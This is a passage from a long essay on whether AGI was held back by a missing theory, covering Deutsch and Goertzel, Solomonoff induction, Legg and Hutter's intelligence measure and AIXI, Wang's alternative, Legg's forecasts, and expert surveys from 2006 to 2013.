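Goertzel conceded that integration, unlike hardware and money, was a conceptual reason for the delay, and he agreed with Deutsch that AI researchers had generally misunderstood general intelligence. The two men were closer than the tone of their exchange suggests, since both believed that the lack of an idea had held AI back. Goertzel thought that idea was the design principle behind CogPrime. Deutsch thought it was a theory of knowledge that nobody had yet, and he did not expect engineers to find it by building systems.

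A funder who believed Goertzel should have paid for his team of 33 rather than for another Watson, while one who believed Deutsch should have spent nothing yet on AGI programmers or computers, and at most paid a few philosophers. Deutsch's funder would also have had no way to check on progress. Deutsch wrote in 2019 that researchers must give up defining a testable objective and training the program to meet it, and that any testing along the way might do harm. Goertzel could not offer convincing interim results either. An unsure funder could have backed both. Five philosophers, at the $130,000 a year Goertzel allowed for each of his staff, would have cost $650,000, or 13% of his annual budget.

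### Deutsch on language models

Language models have not changed Deutsch's mind. In a 2025 podcast interview, Sana's *David Deutsch*, he said that they let him write perhaps twice as fast and were going in a great direction, but one "almost the opposite" of the direction of AGI. His 2019 essay suggests why. Designers improve chess programs by focusing them ever more narrowly on moves that serve the fixed goal of winning, while an AGI could decide to play for an interesting position, invent a new game or refuse to play. This contrast fits chess programs better than language models, which will readily invent a new game on request.

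Gustav Söderström, co-president of Spotify, suggested to Deutsch that if engineers roughly copied the neuron and got human-like output from language models, the simplest explanation was that the models do what we do. Deutsch answered that people also do many things that create no knowledge. Adding 357 to 753 in one's head is mindless, he said, so a machine that matches us at such tasks need not be creative. When the interviewers asked what would be a sign of AGI, he said a book or paper that explained what general intelligence is, rather than anything in a machine.

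Later that year Deutsch accepted a different sign. TelecomLive's *'Would that be enough to convince you'* describes an event in Berlin on 24 September 2025, where the host surprised Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, by connecting him with Deutsch in Oxford. Altman asked about a future model, GPT-8, that solved quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling quantum theory with Einstein's theory of gravitation, and could explain how it found the solution and why it had picked that problem. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing. He added that human thinking is primarily about choosing motivations, not acting on given ones.

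This was a large concession from Deutsch, since GPT-8 would presumably come from the kind of training he had told researchers to abandon, and its makers might have no theory of explanation at all. Windows Central, reporting on the exchange, objected that such a model might still not master a wide range of subjects. That objection is weak against Deutsch's position, because he regards the ability to create explanations as inherently general.

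Others think language models have already passed a fair test. In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) describes a commentary in *Nature* that calls them AGI because they perform well enough across enough fields, by the standard we apply to people. Salvaggio considers this circular, since engineers designed the models to produce the language that people take as evidence of intelligence. His objection is fair against any test that rewards a machine for sounding human, but it is much weaker against mathematical proofs, which are right or wrong however they sound.

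The best answers to Deutsch therefore come from mathematics. In the first half of 2026, Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, used ChatGPT to solve Erdős Problem #1196, a 60-year-old question about sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) reports that the model supplied the main idea and that leading mathematicians verified it. This makes it hard to claim that such programs only rearrange what people already know. But the model did not choose the problem, and mathematics has an unusually clear test of success. Deutsch can still argue that it takes more to decide what is worth explaining, and to explain something about the physical world.

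An achievement smaller than a theory of quantum gravity could count against Deutsch's thesis that strong AI needed a breakthrough in philosophy first. Suppose engineers use ordinary methods, without any theory of creativity, to train a system that notices a problem nobody has set it, proposes a new explanation, and finds and repairs the faults in it. Suppose specialists then judge this explanation better than existing ones. A single case might be due to luck or hidden human help, but several in unrelated sciences would show that the breakthrough wasn't needed first. Deutsch's defenders could reply that the engineers had found the right philosophy without knowing it. That reply would make the thesis impossible to refute, which Popper considered a serious fault in a theory about the world.

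Some LessWrong readers complained instead that Deutsch had not mentioned Ray Solomonoff's mathematical account of induction, published in the 1960s, which they thought already provided much of the theory he was asking for.

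## Was a mathematical theory of intelligence already available?

Solomonoff's account of induction begins with a list of every possible computer program. Each program is a hypothesis about the data, and the method keeps it as long as its output matches everything observed so far. Deutsch objected that Bayes's theorem can adjust existing guesses but cannot supply new ones. Solomonoff's method gets around this by brute force, because its list already includes every guess that can be written as a program.

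The method gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^−ℓ, so every extra bit halves the weight. Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, write the probability of a string of data x as

M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x

We find the probability that the next bit is a 1 by dividing M for the data followed by a 1 by M for the data alone. This is an exact form of Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Suppose someone taking an intelligence test must give the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people answer 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and it gives 58 for k = 5. A program that keeps adding 2 is shorter than one that computes this formula, so the method gives 10 a higher probability than 58.

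Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist then working in Switzerland, extended the idea from predicting to acting, and his student Shane Legg helped him turn it into a definition of intelligence. They held a third position in the dispute, that the theory McCarthy and Yudkowsky thought was missing already existed and researchers now had to approximate it on real computers. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) claimed to have reduced the problem of AI to "(mere) computational questions".

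### A score for every agent

Legg and Hutter first gathered the definitions that psychologists and AI researchers had proposed, in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007). They then condensed what these definitions had in common into one sentence, and *Universal Intelligence* (2007) defines intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

An agent here is anything that receives observations and sends out actions. The environment is whatever it interacts with, and it also sends the agent rewards, numbers that indicate how well the agent is doing. The total reward in any one environment is at most 1. Almost any game or test fits this form. The score of an agent π is then

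Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ)

where the sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.

Suppose there were only two environments, a button game with K = 2 and a board game with K = 5. (Real games would need far more bits.) Their weights are 1/4 and 1/32. A versatile agent earns 0.8 in the button game and 0.2 in the board game, while a specialist earns 0.1 and 1.0:

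versatile agent: 0.8 × 1/4 + 0.2 × 1/32 ≈ 0.206

specialist: 0.1 × 1/4 + 1.0 × 1/32 ≈ 0.056

The versatile agent scores almost four times as much, although the specialist plays the more complex game perfectly. Legg and Hutter concluded that Deep Blue would score very low. A crude program that only records which action has brought reward after each observation would score higher, because it can learn a little in almost any environment.

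This was the kind of single scale that the Knoxville group could not agree on. But nobody can calculate the score, because no program can compute K for every environment. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) warned that turning the definition into a practical test was not straightforward, and offered an approximation.

### The ideal agent and its cost

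Hutter's AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. At each step it takes every program that would have produced its whole experience so far, weights the programs by length, and uses them to predict what each possible plan would bring. It then takes the first action of the best plan. In symbols, its action at time t, looking m steps ahead, is

aₜ = arg max(aₜ) Σ(oₜrₜ) … max(aₜ₊ₘ) Σ(oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ) [rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ] × Σ(q) 2^−ℓ(q)

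The last sum runs over every program q that outputs exactly those observations o and rewards r when it receives the actions a. In the alternating sums and maxima, the sums average over what the environment might do, and the maxima pick the best action at each later step.

For example, suppose only two programs fit an agent's experience, one of 10 bits and one of 12. Their weights are in the ratio 4 to 1, so they have probabilities of 80% and 20%. The first program predicts a reward of 1 for pressing the left button and nothing for the right. The second predicts nothing for the left and 3 for the right. If AIXI looks one step ahead, it expects a reward of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 from the left button and 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 from the right, so it presses the left. If no reward comes, AIXI rules out the first program and presses the right button next time.

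The formula passes the test in Yudkowsky's *Dreams of AI Design* better than CogPrime did, because every symbol in it has an exact meaning.

No computer can run AIXI, however, because it would have to work out which programs eventually stop, which is provably impossible. A computer can get closer to AIXI's answer by running the programs for longer, but it can never determine how close it is.

Hutter therefore designed a bounded version, AIXItl. It considers only programs of up to l bits and gives each of them t steps of computing per action. Each program proposes an action, together with a claim about the reward it will earn, and AIXItl follows the one with the highest claim that it can prove. Hutter showed that it does at least as well as any other agent within the same limits that can justify its choices in this way. The cost per action is about

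t × 2^l

A program of 100 bits is about as long as 12 typed characters, and there are 2¹⁰⁰, or 1.27 × 10³⁰, strings of that length. Even if each needed only one operation, Tianhe-1A, the fastest computer of 2010, would take

1.27 × 10³⁰ ÷ (2.57 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁴ seconds

or about 16 million years, to choose one action. For programs of 1,000 bytes, still very short, the number of strings is about 10²⁴⁰⁸. Faster hardware barely helps, because each extra bit doubles the work. If computers doubled in speed every year, as Kurzweil expected, AIXItl could handle programs one bit longer each year. It also has to search for its proofs before it starts, which Hutter expected to take even longer. He accepted that it could run only in toy environments.

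### A version that ran on a workstation

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) kept the outline of AIXI and replaced the two parts that were impossible to carry out. Hutter co-wrote the paper with four others.

For learning, they replaced the list of all programs with a much smaller set of rules that predict the next bit from the most recent ones. One such rule might be that a 1 usually follows two 0s. An existing method, context tree weighting, can average over an enormous number of these rules at once, giving simpler ones more weight. For planning, they used Monte Carlo tree search. The agent samples some possible futures at random from its own predictions instead of calculating all of them, and it takes more samples for actions that have looked good so far.

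They tested the agent on nine small games without telling it the rules. In one, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a pot of gold behind the other. Opening the right door earns 10, and opening the wrong one costs 100. The agent can also listen, which costs 1 and indicates the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. Opening a door after listening once is a bad bet:

0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5

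If two reports agree, the chance that they are right rises to about 97%, and opening the other door has an expected reward of about +6.7. A good player therefore listens at least twice, and the agent had to learn this from its own rewards.

Veness and colleagues reported what the agent needed for near-optimal play in eight of the games:

| Game | Steps of experience | Seconds of search per action |
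|---|---|---|
| Maze with four cells | 5,000 | 0.1 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 0.5 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 |
| Tiger, with a chair to stand up from first | 50,000 | 12.6 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 0.3 |
| Tic-tac-toe against random moves | 500,000 | 4.1 |
| Rock-paper-scissors against a predictable opponent | 10,000 | 2.5 |
| Poker with three cards | 5,000,000 | 0.1 |

All this ran on one workstation with eight processor cores and 24 gigabytes of memory. The agent matched or outperformed the two learning programs it was compared with.

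The ninth game was a version of Pacman in which the agent sees only nearby walls and whatever is in its line of sight, and can smell food a few squares away. Actions, observations and rewards take up 26 bits per step, so an exhaustive search four steps ahead could involve up to 2¹⁰⁴ sequences. The agent sampled 500 futures per move while it was learning. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but it didn't learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, which would have let it eat them.

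Veness and colleagues had shown for the first time that the theory could guide the design of a working program, but not that only engineering remained. The agent was fast because they had limited its hypotheses to rules about at most the last 96 bits, and a single photograph contains millions. They wrote that it would be unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound. Going further required a class of hypotheses broad enough for the real world but small enough to learn, and the theory of AIXI doesn't identify one. David Silver, another of the five, later led the work on AlphaGo, which used the same kind of search.

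### Is the ideal the right one?

The score depends on the programming language in which we measure K, which Legg and Hutter called the reference machine. Suppose another language makes the board game in the toy case simple (K = 2) and the button game complex (K = 5). The specialist now scores 0.253 and the versatile agent 0.075, which reverses their order.

The usual reply is that a program of fixed length can translate between any two general-purpose languages, so switching languages can't change K by more than that length. But a 100-bit translator can still change a weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. This matters less for pure prediction, where enough data eventually outweighs any starting weights, than for an agent, which may never get that data. For example, a language might have a very short program for a world in which any departure from one routine ends all future reward. An AIXI that starts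 with this belief may never leave the routine, so it never finds out that the belief is false. Leike and Hutter (2015) studied harmful starting weights of this kind in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explicitly defines the intelligence score relative to the chosen weights.

Legg and Hutter admitted in 2007 that they had no elegant way to choose the reference machine. They recommended a simple one and expected the choice to make little difference for highly intelligent agents. That is plausible for the languages people actually use, but their approach falls short of the unbiased measure they wanted. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further and rejects Occam's razor as the justification for the weights, though it endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions.

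Another objection is that AIXI is modelled as separate from its world. Hutter treated the agent and the environment as two machines that exchange messages, each with working memory that the other cannot reach. A real robot's computer is part of the world, and a falling rock can destroy it. AIXI cannot properly represent itself as part of the world, because each of its hypotheses is a program that a computer could run, and no computer could run AIXI.

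Hutter discussed part of this problem. A robot that receives less reward when its hardware malfunctions has a reason to look after itself, but its battery may go flat before the robot learns to recharge it. He concluded that such robots need some built-in abilities, as animals have reflexes. This is sensible engineering advice, but it implies that the formula is not a complete design for an agent in the physical world.

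The most serious objection for anyone who wanted to build strong AI is that a definition of the best agent doesn't explain how to approximate it. In chess, perfect play means searching every continuation to the end of the game. Programmers did get Deep Blue by approximating that search, but only after decades of work on what to search and how to judge a position. Hutter replied that a formal theory is often a great step towards solving a problem even if nobody can compute with it. But he also raised the possibility that evolution had accumulated so much information in our genes that nobody could derive an efficient program from a simple definition, in which case AIXI would leave out most of the problem.

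### Wang's alternative

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, put that missing part at the centre of his theory. According to *A Discussion to Qualify Intelligence* (2014), he proposed his first working definition of intelligence in 1995. He defines intelligence as the ability to adapt while "operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (2022) explains that under this condition the system has limited memory and processing time, it must work in real time, and its designers must not fix the content of its tasks in advance.

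By Wang's definition, AIXI is not intelligent at all, because it has unlimited resources. It can consider every fact, so it never has to select which of a million facts to consider, which is the difficulty in McCarthy's barometer puzzle. Wang thought that intelligence consists of coping with this difficulty.

Legg and Hutter answered that adding a resource limit to the definition of intelligence was "either superfluous, or wrong". If every real system has limits, the definition does not need to mention them. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. And we would not call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human because its brain was smaller.

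Their argument works well for measuring a finished machine, since an employer wants to know what it can do. Wang's definition is harder to use that way. As *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) points out, he meant the effort to adapt more than the outcome, so a mouse that makes the most of its small brain might qualify as highly intelligent. But Wang was right about what makes such a machine difficult to build. Without AIXI's infinite computing power, a builder has to find a way to use a limited amount well, and Hutter had no general answer to that problem. NARS, the reasoning program Wang built on his own principles, has not come near human ability either.

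### Universal prediction and neural networks

One proposed test of intelligence that Legg and Hutter discussed, text compression, now looks important. A program that predicts text well can also compress it, since it needs to store only what it failed to predict. A character it gave a probability of 1/2 takes one bit to store, and one it gave 1/4 takes two. The best programs of the time needed about 1.5 bits per character of English, while people needed about one. Legg and Hutter noted that extremely good prediction of dialogue would be enough to pass the Turing test, but they thought it unclear whether a powerful compressor could easily be turned into a general AI.

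Language models learn by reducing this same loss, so researchers have asked whether they approximate Solomonoff's predictor. In 2024 Jordi Grau-Moya, Hutter and colleagues trained neural networks on the output of randomly generated programs to see whether the networks would learn to predict in Solomonoff's way. Wan and Mei present large language models as approximations of his predictor that a computer can run. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) takes the opposite view.

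The ideal predictor is guaranteed to keep its total error over all time within a limit. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, investigated whether an imperfect copy keeps this guarantee. They used a quantity η to measure how far the copy's probabilities stray from the ideal ones, and proved that the total expected squared error stays limited if η does. Averaged over environments using the ideal predictor's own weights, the extra error grows at most in proportion to η. They also extended the analysis to networks trained on a finite number of samples, where η may have no limit.

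These results support the third position because they show that a good enough approximation keeps much of what makes the ideal attractive. They don't show that any existing language model is a good enough approximation. Such models learn from text that people wrote, which is very different from the output of random programs. The theory also came mostly after the models, which engineers developed largely by scaling up networks rather than by starting from AIXI. Li and Teng begin by observing that nobody yet fully understands why this training produces such broad abilities.

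### Legg's forecasts

AIXI can't be used to predict when strong AI will arrive, because no theorem establishes how long it will take to find a good approximation. Legg still made one of the most precise forecasts of the period. The blog post *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (Al Fin, December 2009) reported that Legg expected human-level AI between about 2025 and 2028, with a 90% chance that it would come between 2018 and 2036. He also expected computers that could do 10¹⁸ calculations per second to be commonplace by 2020. That was too optimistic, since even the supercomputer Frontier only reached this speed in 2022.

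At the end of 2011 Legg left his forecast unchanged. He described it as a distribution that peaked at 2025, with a mean of 2028, which puts the 50% date at about 2027. He also expected an impressive early version within eight years, a single system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language that had learned nearly all of these abilities. By the end of 2019 separate programs could do most of this, but no single system could do it all.

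Legg co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010 and has kept nearly the same forecast date since. In a December 2025 interview, reported in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he defined minimal AGI as an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expected full AGI, which would also match exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years after minimal AGI. His older forecast was for AGI of "roughly human level", which could describe either stage. He now gives a 50% chance by 2028 only for minimal AGI.

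## What did the expert surveys of 2006 to 2013 ask and find?

Few researchers stated their forecasts as exactly as Legg did, but between 2006 and 2013 several people asked groups of experts for theirs, at conferences, by email and online. They mostly asked when strong AI would arrive. Only a few of their questions, about funding, brain science and promising methods, dealt with what it would take to build it.

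### AI@50 and Klein's online poll

In July 2006 Dartmouth College held a conference, AI@50, for the fiftieth anniversary of the summer project that gave AI its name. Five of the original participants came, including McCarthy and Minsky. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid for several dozen graduate students and young researchers to attend. Over three days the audience answered multiple-choice questions with wireless voting devices. The organisers never published the results but later gave them to Müller and Bostrom (2016), who printed three of them in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*.

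The best-known question was when, at the earliest, machines would be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 people who voted, 50 (41%) chose "more than 50 years" and another 50 chose "never". The remaining 23 expected it within 50 years. McCarthy said at the conference that human-level AI by 2056 was likely but not assured, a more hopeful view than most of his audience held.

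The question echoes the 1955 proposal for the summer project. Two fifths of the voters apparently thought nobody would ever build such a machine. But according to AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey*, Luke Muehlhauser pointed out that "every aspect" could include consciousness. Someone who agreed with Searle might have voted "never" and still expected machines to do every human job.

The two other published questions are less well known but more informative about the dispute. One asked when people would understand the brain's basic operations, or "mental steps", well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought. Of 89 voters, 5 said people already did, 39 said within 50 years, 26 chose "within the next 100 years or more" and 19 said never. The other asked about the brain's architecture, meaning how it organises its control. Of 110 voters, 51 expected sufficient understanding within 50 years,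 44 expected it later and 15 said never.

Of 89 voters, 84 thought science did not yet understand human thought well enough to simulate it. This fits the missing-theory view, but the question was worded as if engineers would work from an understanding of the brain, so Goertzel could have voted with the majority and still believed he had a workable design.

Many voters also seem to have thought that understanding the brain would not be enough. Fifty-one people expected to understand its architecture within 50 years, but only 23 expected the machine in that time. At least 28 of the 51 must have expected the machine later or never, unless some of them skipped that question. They may have thought that a lot of engineering would remain, or read "every other aspect of human intelligence" as a higher standard than "human thought".

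In 2007 the futurist Bruce Klein, who worked for Goertzel's company Novamente and for the Singularity Institute, asked online, "When will AI surpass human-level intelligence?" According to AI Impacts' *Klein AGI Survey*, he got 888 answers from unspecified "friends", and about half of them gave a date before 2050. Klein did not ask how AI would surpass that level.

### What would $100 billion a year change?

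In March 2009 Ben Goertzel, his father Ted and the researcher Seth Baum questioned 21 people at AGI-09, the second AGI conference. They described the group in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010), an article for *h+ Magazine*. Eleven were academics, six of them PhD students. Most of the others worked for companies or independent research organisations, and one was a patent attorney. All but four said they were actively doing AI research.

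The respondents estimated when AI would reach four milestones: passing the Turing test, solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil (about nine years old), doing science worthy of a Nobel Prize, and going beyond human intelligence. For each, they gave a best guess and the years by which they thought it 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% likely. Elhefnawy (2010), in a blog post also called *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, counted that 15 of the 21 respondents expected a computer to pass the Turing test by the 2040s. He also noted that a significant share answered "never", especially for superhuman intelligence.

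The survey then asked them to suppose that AGI research received $100 billion a year, and their predicted dates moved by only a few years. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* notes that a typo sometimes changed the amount to $1 billion. Goertzel's 2010 plan would have cost about $5 million a year, so $100 billion was 20,000 times its budget and $1 billion was 200 times.

Many of them explained that progress required theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated and capable researchers, and that these breakthroughs didn't depend on massive funding. One wrote that "AGI requires more theoretical study than real investment". This is very close to the missing-theory view, and most of the people who expressed it were trying to build AGI. Minsky had similarly called at AI@50 for a few bright researchers who would follow their own good ideas. Goertzel and colleagues thought that the respondents were very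 likely sincere, since they would have gained the most from more funding.

But other respondents gave reasons that a supporter of the engineering view could share, because they did not imply that a basic idea was missing. Some thought that large sums would turn researchers into administrators and fundraisers, or help the field's leaders suppress dissent. Several recalled well-funded programmes that had failed because they were committed to a single approach, such as Japan's Fifth Generation project of the 1980s. One thought that AGI would need better tools, each built with the previous ones, and that money could not speed this up much.

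The size of the sum also makes the answers hard to interpret. Someone who believed in a budget like Goertzel's had little reason to think $100 billion a year would help much more. Several respondents recommended modest grants to a variety of groups with different approaches. A question about $10 million or $50 million a year would have better tested whether they thought known methods lacked only funding. The answers are good evidence that most of these researchers did not believe in a crash programme, but weaker evidence that they thought money was unimportant.

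Their views on methods were closer to Goertzel's. The options were a design that combined several approaches and seven specific approaches: large-scale hand-written knowledge, logic for uncertain statements, probability theory, neural networks, programs that evolve, mathematical theory, and nonlinear dynamical systems.

None of the specific techniques had strong support from more than a few people, though probability theory did best. In *How long until human-level AI?*, the academic paper on the survey, Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) report that a majority preferred integrating different techniques. This suggests many respondents thought the existing methods were useful but no single one would be enough. It doesn't show that they knew how to combine them. Someone could favour integration and still think, as Goertzel did, that it depended on a principle the rest of the field had missed.

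The respondents also disagreed over the order of the milestones, except that none expected superhuman intelligence to come before the others. One argued that Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine that could do such science would have to hide its superiority to pass for a human. Another thought that both required the same intelligence, but that the Turing test also required faking human irrationality and emotion. A third expected the school test to come first, since better language processing might be enough to pass it without a child's intelligence.

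Some of this disagreement was about the tests, since "Turing test" can mean a five-minute chat or a much more searching conversation. The interviewers encouraged people who asked to assume an hour-long one. But the respondents also disagreed about which abilities depend on which others, and participants at the Knoxville workshop had the same difficulty seven months later. An engineer with a complete plan for a machine can usually tell which parts to build first. These researchers had no such shared plan, although one of them might have had a good plan individually.

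### Oxford, Kruel and Hanson

The Future of Humanity Institute held a conference on machine intelligence in Oxford in January 2011 and handed out a questionnaire there. Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) published the answers in *Machine Intelligence Survey*. They received 35 forms, from about 41% of the participants. The respondents included six philosophers, eight people from AI and robotics and eight from computer science and engineering.

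The questionnaire defined human-level machine intelligence as a system that could "substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks", including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. Respondents estimated the years by which such a system would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing if no global catastrophe stopped progress. The median answers were 2028, 2050 and 2150. For the 50% date, the middle half of the answers ran from 2040 to 2080, and the latest was 3050. Two respondents thought human-level AI was impossible.

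Sandberg and Bostrom also asked how similar the first such system would be to a human brain. Of the 32 people who answered, 8 expected whole brain emulation or something extremely close to biology, 12 expected a system substantially inspired by biology, and 12 expected a completely artificial one, related to the brain as a plane is to a bird. Chance could easily explain these differences, so the group had no clear favourite. If the conference was typical, people who had thought a good deal about strong AI didn't even agree on which science it would come from.

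Respondents were asked to name an achievement after which they would expect human-level AI within five years. Nine of the 24 answers mentioned an emulated or artificial animal, such as a rat, a dog or a monkey. Others mentioned an AI with the abilities of a toddler, or one that could do AI research as well as a human. Only two clearly named an advance in understanding: agreement that scientists understood the core algorithms of the human brain, and a general understanding of how to build flexible representations of many different subjects.

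Respondents were asked for a sign that strong AI was near, and a working rat is much easier to recognise than a correct theory. Someone who believed that no one could build the rat without a new theory might still have chosen the rat, so the answers don't show that few respondents cared about theory.

The respondents thought that industry, academia or the military would probably build the first human-level AI, and generally gave small groups and open-source projects lower chances. This is somewhat at odds with the hope at AGI-09 that a few people would make breakthroughs, though both could be right if a small team found the idea and a large organisation built the first machine from it.

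From 2011 to about 2012, Alexander Kruel, a LessWrong contributor, interviewed 37 experts by email, according to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*. He asked them for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI "roughly as good as humans (or better, perhaps unevenly)" at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, assuming favourable political and economic development. The median dates among those who gave all three were 2025, 2035 and 2070. These are earlier than the Oxford dates, but Kruel's definition was easier to satisfy because it left out social skills and most ordinary jobs. About half of his experts worked on AGI.

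Robin Hanson, who had debated Yudkowsky in 2008, asked a different question. From about 2012 he informally asked some ten AI experts how far their own subfields had come towards human-level ability in the past 20 years. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) reports that about half of the answers were between 5% and 10%. At that pace, the whole distance from nothing to human level would take

20 ÷ 0.10 = 200 years to 20 ÷ 0.05 = 400 years

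Only one of the six experts who commented on the pace of progress thought it was increasing. Hanson's question had an advantage, because researchers know more about the past of their own subfield than about the future of AI. But the calculation assumes that progress consists of many small steps at a steady pace, as Hanson expected. If one missing idea was holding back every subfield, researchers could learn little from the previous 20 years about what would happen once somebody found it.

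### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Vincent Müller, a philosopher then at Oxford, and Bostrom ran the largest of these expert surveys between November 2012 and May 2013. They invited 549 people from four groups and received 170 answers. The groups were:

- **PT-AI:** participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI in Thessaloniki, many of them critical of large claims for the field (43 answers from 88 people)
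- **AGI:** participants in two AGI conferences at Oxford in December 2012 (72 of 111)
- **EETN:** members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence (26 of about 250)
- **TOP100:** the hundred most cited living authors in AI (29 of 100)

About 63% of the respondents were computer scientists. Dreyfus refused to take part, because he thought the questionnaire was biased.

Müller and Bostrom asked about "high-level machine intelligence", a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They avoided the terms "artificial intelligence" and "human-level" because they thought these might put some people off. The abbreviation HLMI therefore stands for slightly different things in the two Oxford surveys. They asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. For each probability, respondents could enter a year or tick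 "never".

The table gives the median dates from every survey that produced them. The AI@50 voters and Klein's respondents each gave only one date, without a probability. The table lists these dates under 50%.

| Survey | Answers | What the machine must do | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI@50, 2006 | 123 | Simulate every aspect of human intelligence | – | After 2056 | – |
| Klein, 2007 | 888 | Surpass human-level intelligence | – | 2030–2050 | – |
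| AGI-09, 2009 | 21 | Match a third-grade pupil | 2020 | 2030 | 2075 |
| AGI-09, 2009 | 21 | Pass the Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| AGI-09, 2009 | 21 | Do Nobel-quality science | 2020 | 2045 | 2100 |
| Oxford, 2011 | 35 | Replace humans in virtually all cognitive tasks | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| Kruel, 2011–12 | Up to 37 | Match humans in science, mathematics, engineering and programming | 2025 | 2035 | 2070 |
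| PT-AI, 2012 | 43 | Do most human professions | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI, 2012 | 72 | Do most human professions | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| EETN, 2013 | 26 | Do most human professions | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| TOP100, 2013 | 29 | Do most human professions | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All four groups | 170 | Do most human professions | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

For a 50% date, each respondent names the year by which they think the machine is as likely as not to exist. The median is the middle one of these years, so a median of 2040 means that about half of the respondents named 2040 or earlier and the rest named a later year. Someone whose 50% date is 2040 isn't predicting that the machine will arrive that year, since they give an equal chance that it will come later or never.

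The median does not show how late some of the answers were. If five people answer 2030, 2035, 2045, 2100 and 3000, the median is 2045 and the mean is 2242. The median would still be 2045 if the last answer were 5000. In Müller and Bostrom's combined results, the mean 50% date was 2081, about 40 years after the median.

They also left the "never" answers out of these calculations. This hardly affects the 50% date, for which only seven people ticked "never", but 28 did so for the 90% date. If everyone else gave a year, 2075 is the median of 142 answers. Counting the 28 as later than any year would move the median 14 places further along the ordered list of 170 answers, so the 90% date would probably be later than 2075.

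The combined 50% date of 2040 also depends heavily on the AGI group, which supplied 42% of the answers. The medians of the other three groups were between 2048 and 2050.

### Which research would contribute most?

Before asking for dates, Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute the most to HLMI. Respondents could tick as many as they liked from a list of 17 options, and on average they ticked almost five. The most popular, in slightly plainer words, were:

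| Option | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Designs that integrate several mental abilities | 42.0% |
| Algorithms that neuroscientists find in the brain | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster computers | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Systems with a body | 34.9% |
| Methods that nobody knows yet | 32.5% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% |
| Evolutionary methods | 29.0% |

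Logic-based systems, the approach of McCarthy and Lenat, got 21.3%, and algorithmic complexity theory, the mathematics behind AIXI, got 20.7%. The four groups gave similar answers, except that 46% of the AGI group selected whole brain emulation and nobody in the TOP100 group did.

So about a third of the respondents thought that some completely unknown method might be among the largest contributors. This is the closest any of the surveys came to measuring support for the missing-theory view, but the figure could be too high or too low. It could be too high because someone could expect an unknown method to help a great deal without thinking it necessary. It could be too low because people who ticked cognitive science or neuroscience may have been hoping for discoveries that nobody had yet made. The 37.3% who ticked faster hardware did not necessarily believe that hardware and known methods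 would be enough.

Müller and Bostrom report that 17.8% of the respondents, or about 30 people, ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". This figure is hard to believe, because anyone who meant the answer literally should also have ticked "never" for all three dates, and only two people ticked it for the 10% date. Either most of the 30 left the dates blank or they meant something weaker, so small differences between the other percentages probably don't mean much.

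No survey from these years directly asked whether known methods would produce strong AI, given enough money, programmers and computers, or whether a new basic theory was needed first. McCarthy's claim that most AI researchers believed new fundamental ideas were needed therefore remained untested. The comments at AGI-09 support it, but they came from a small group at the edge of the field. The TOP100 were much closer to the colleagues he had in mind, but only 29 of them answered.

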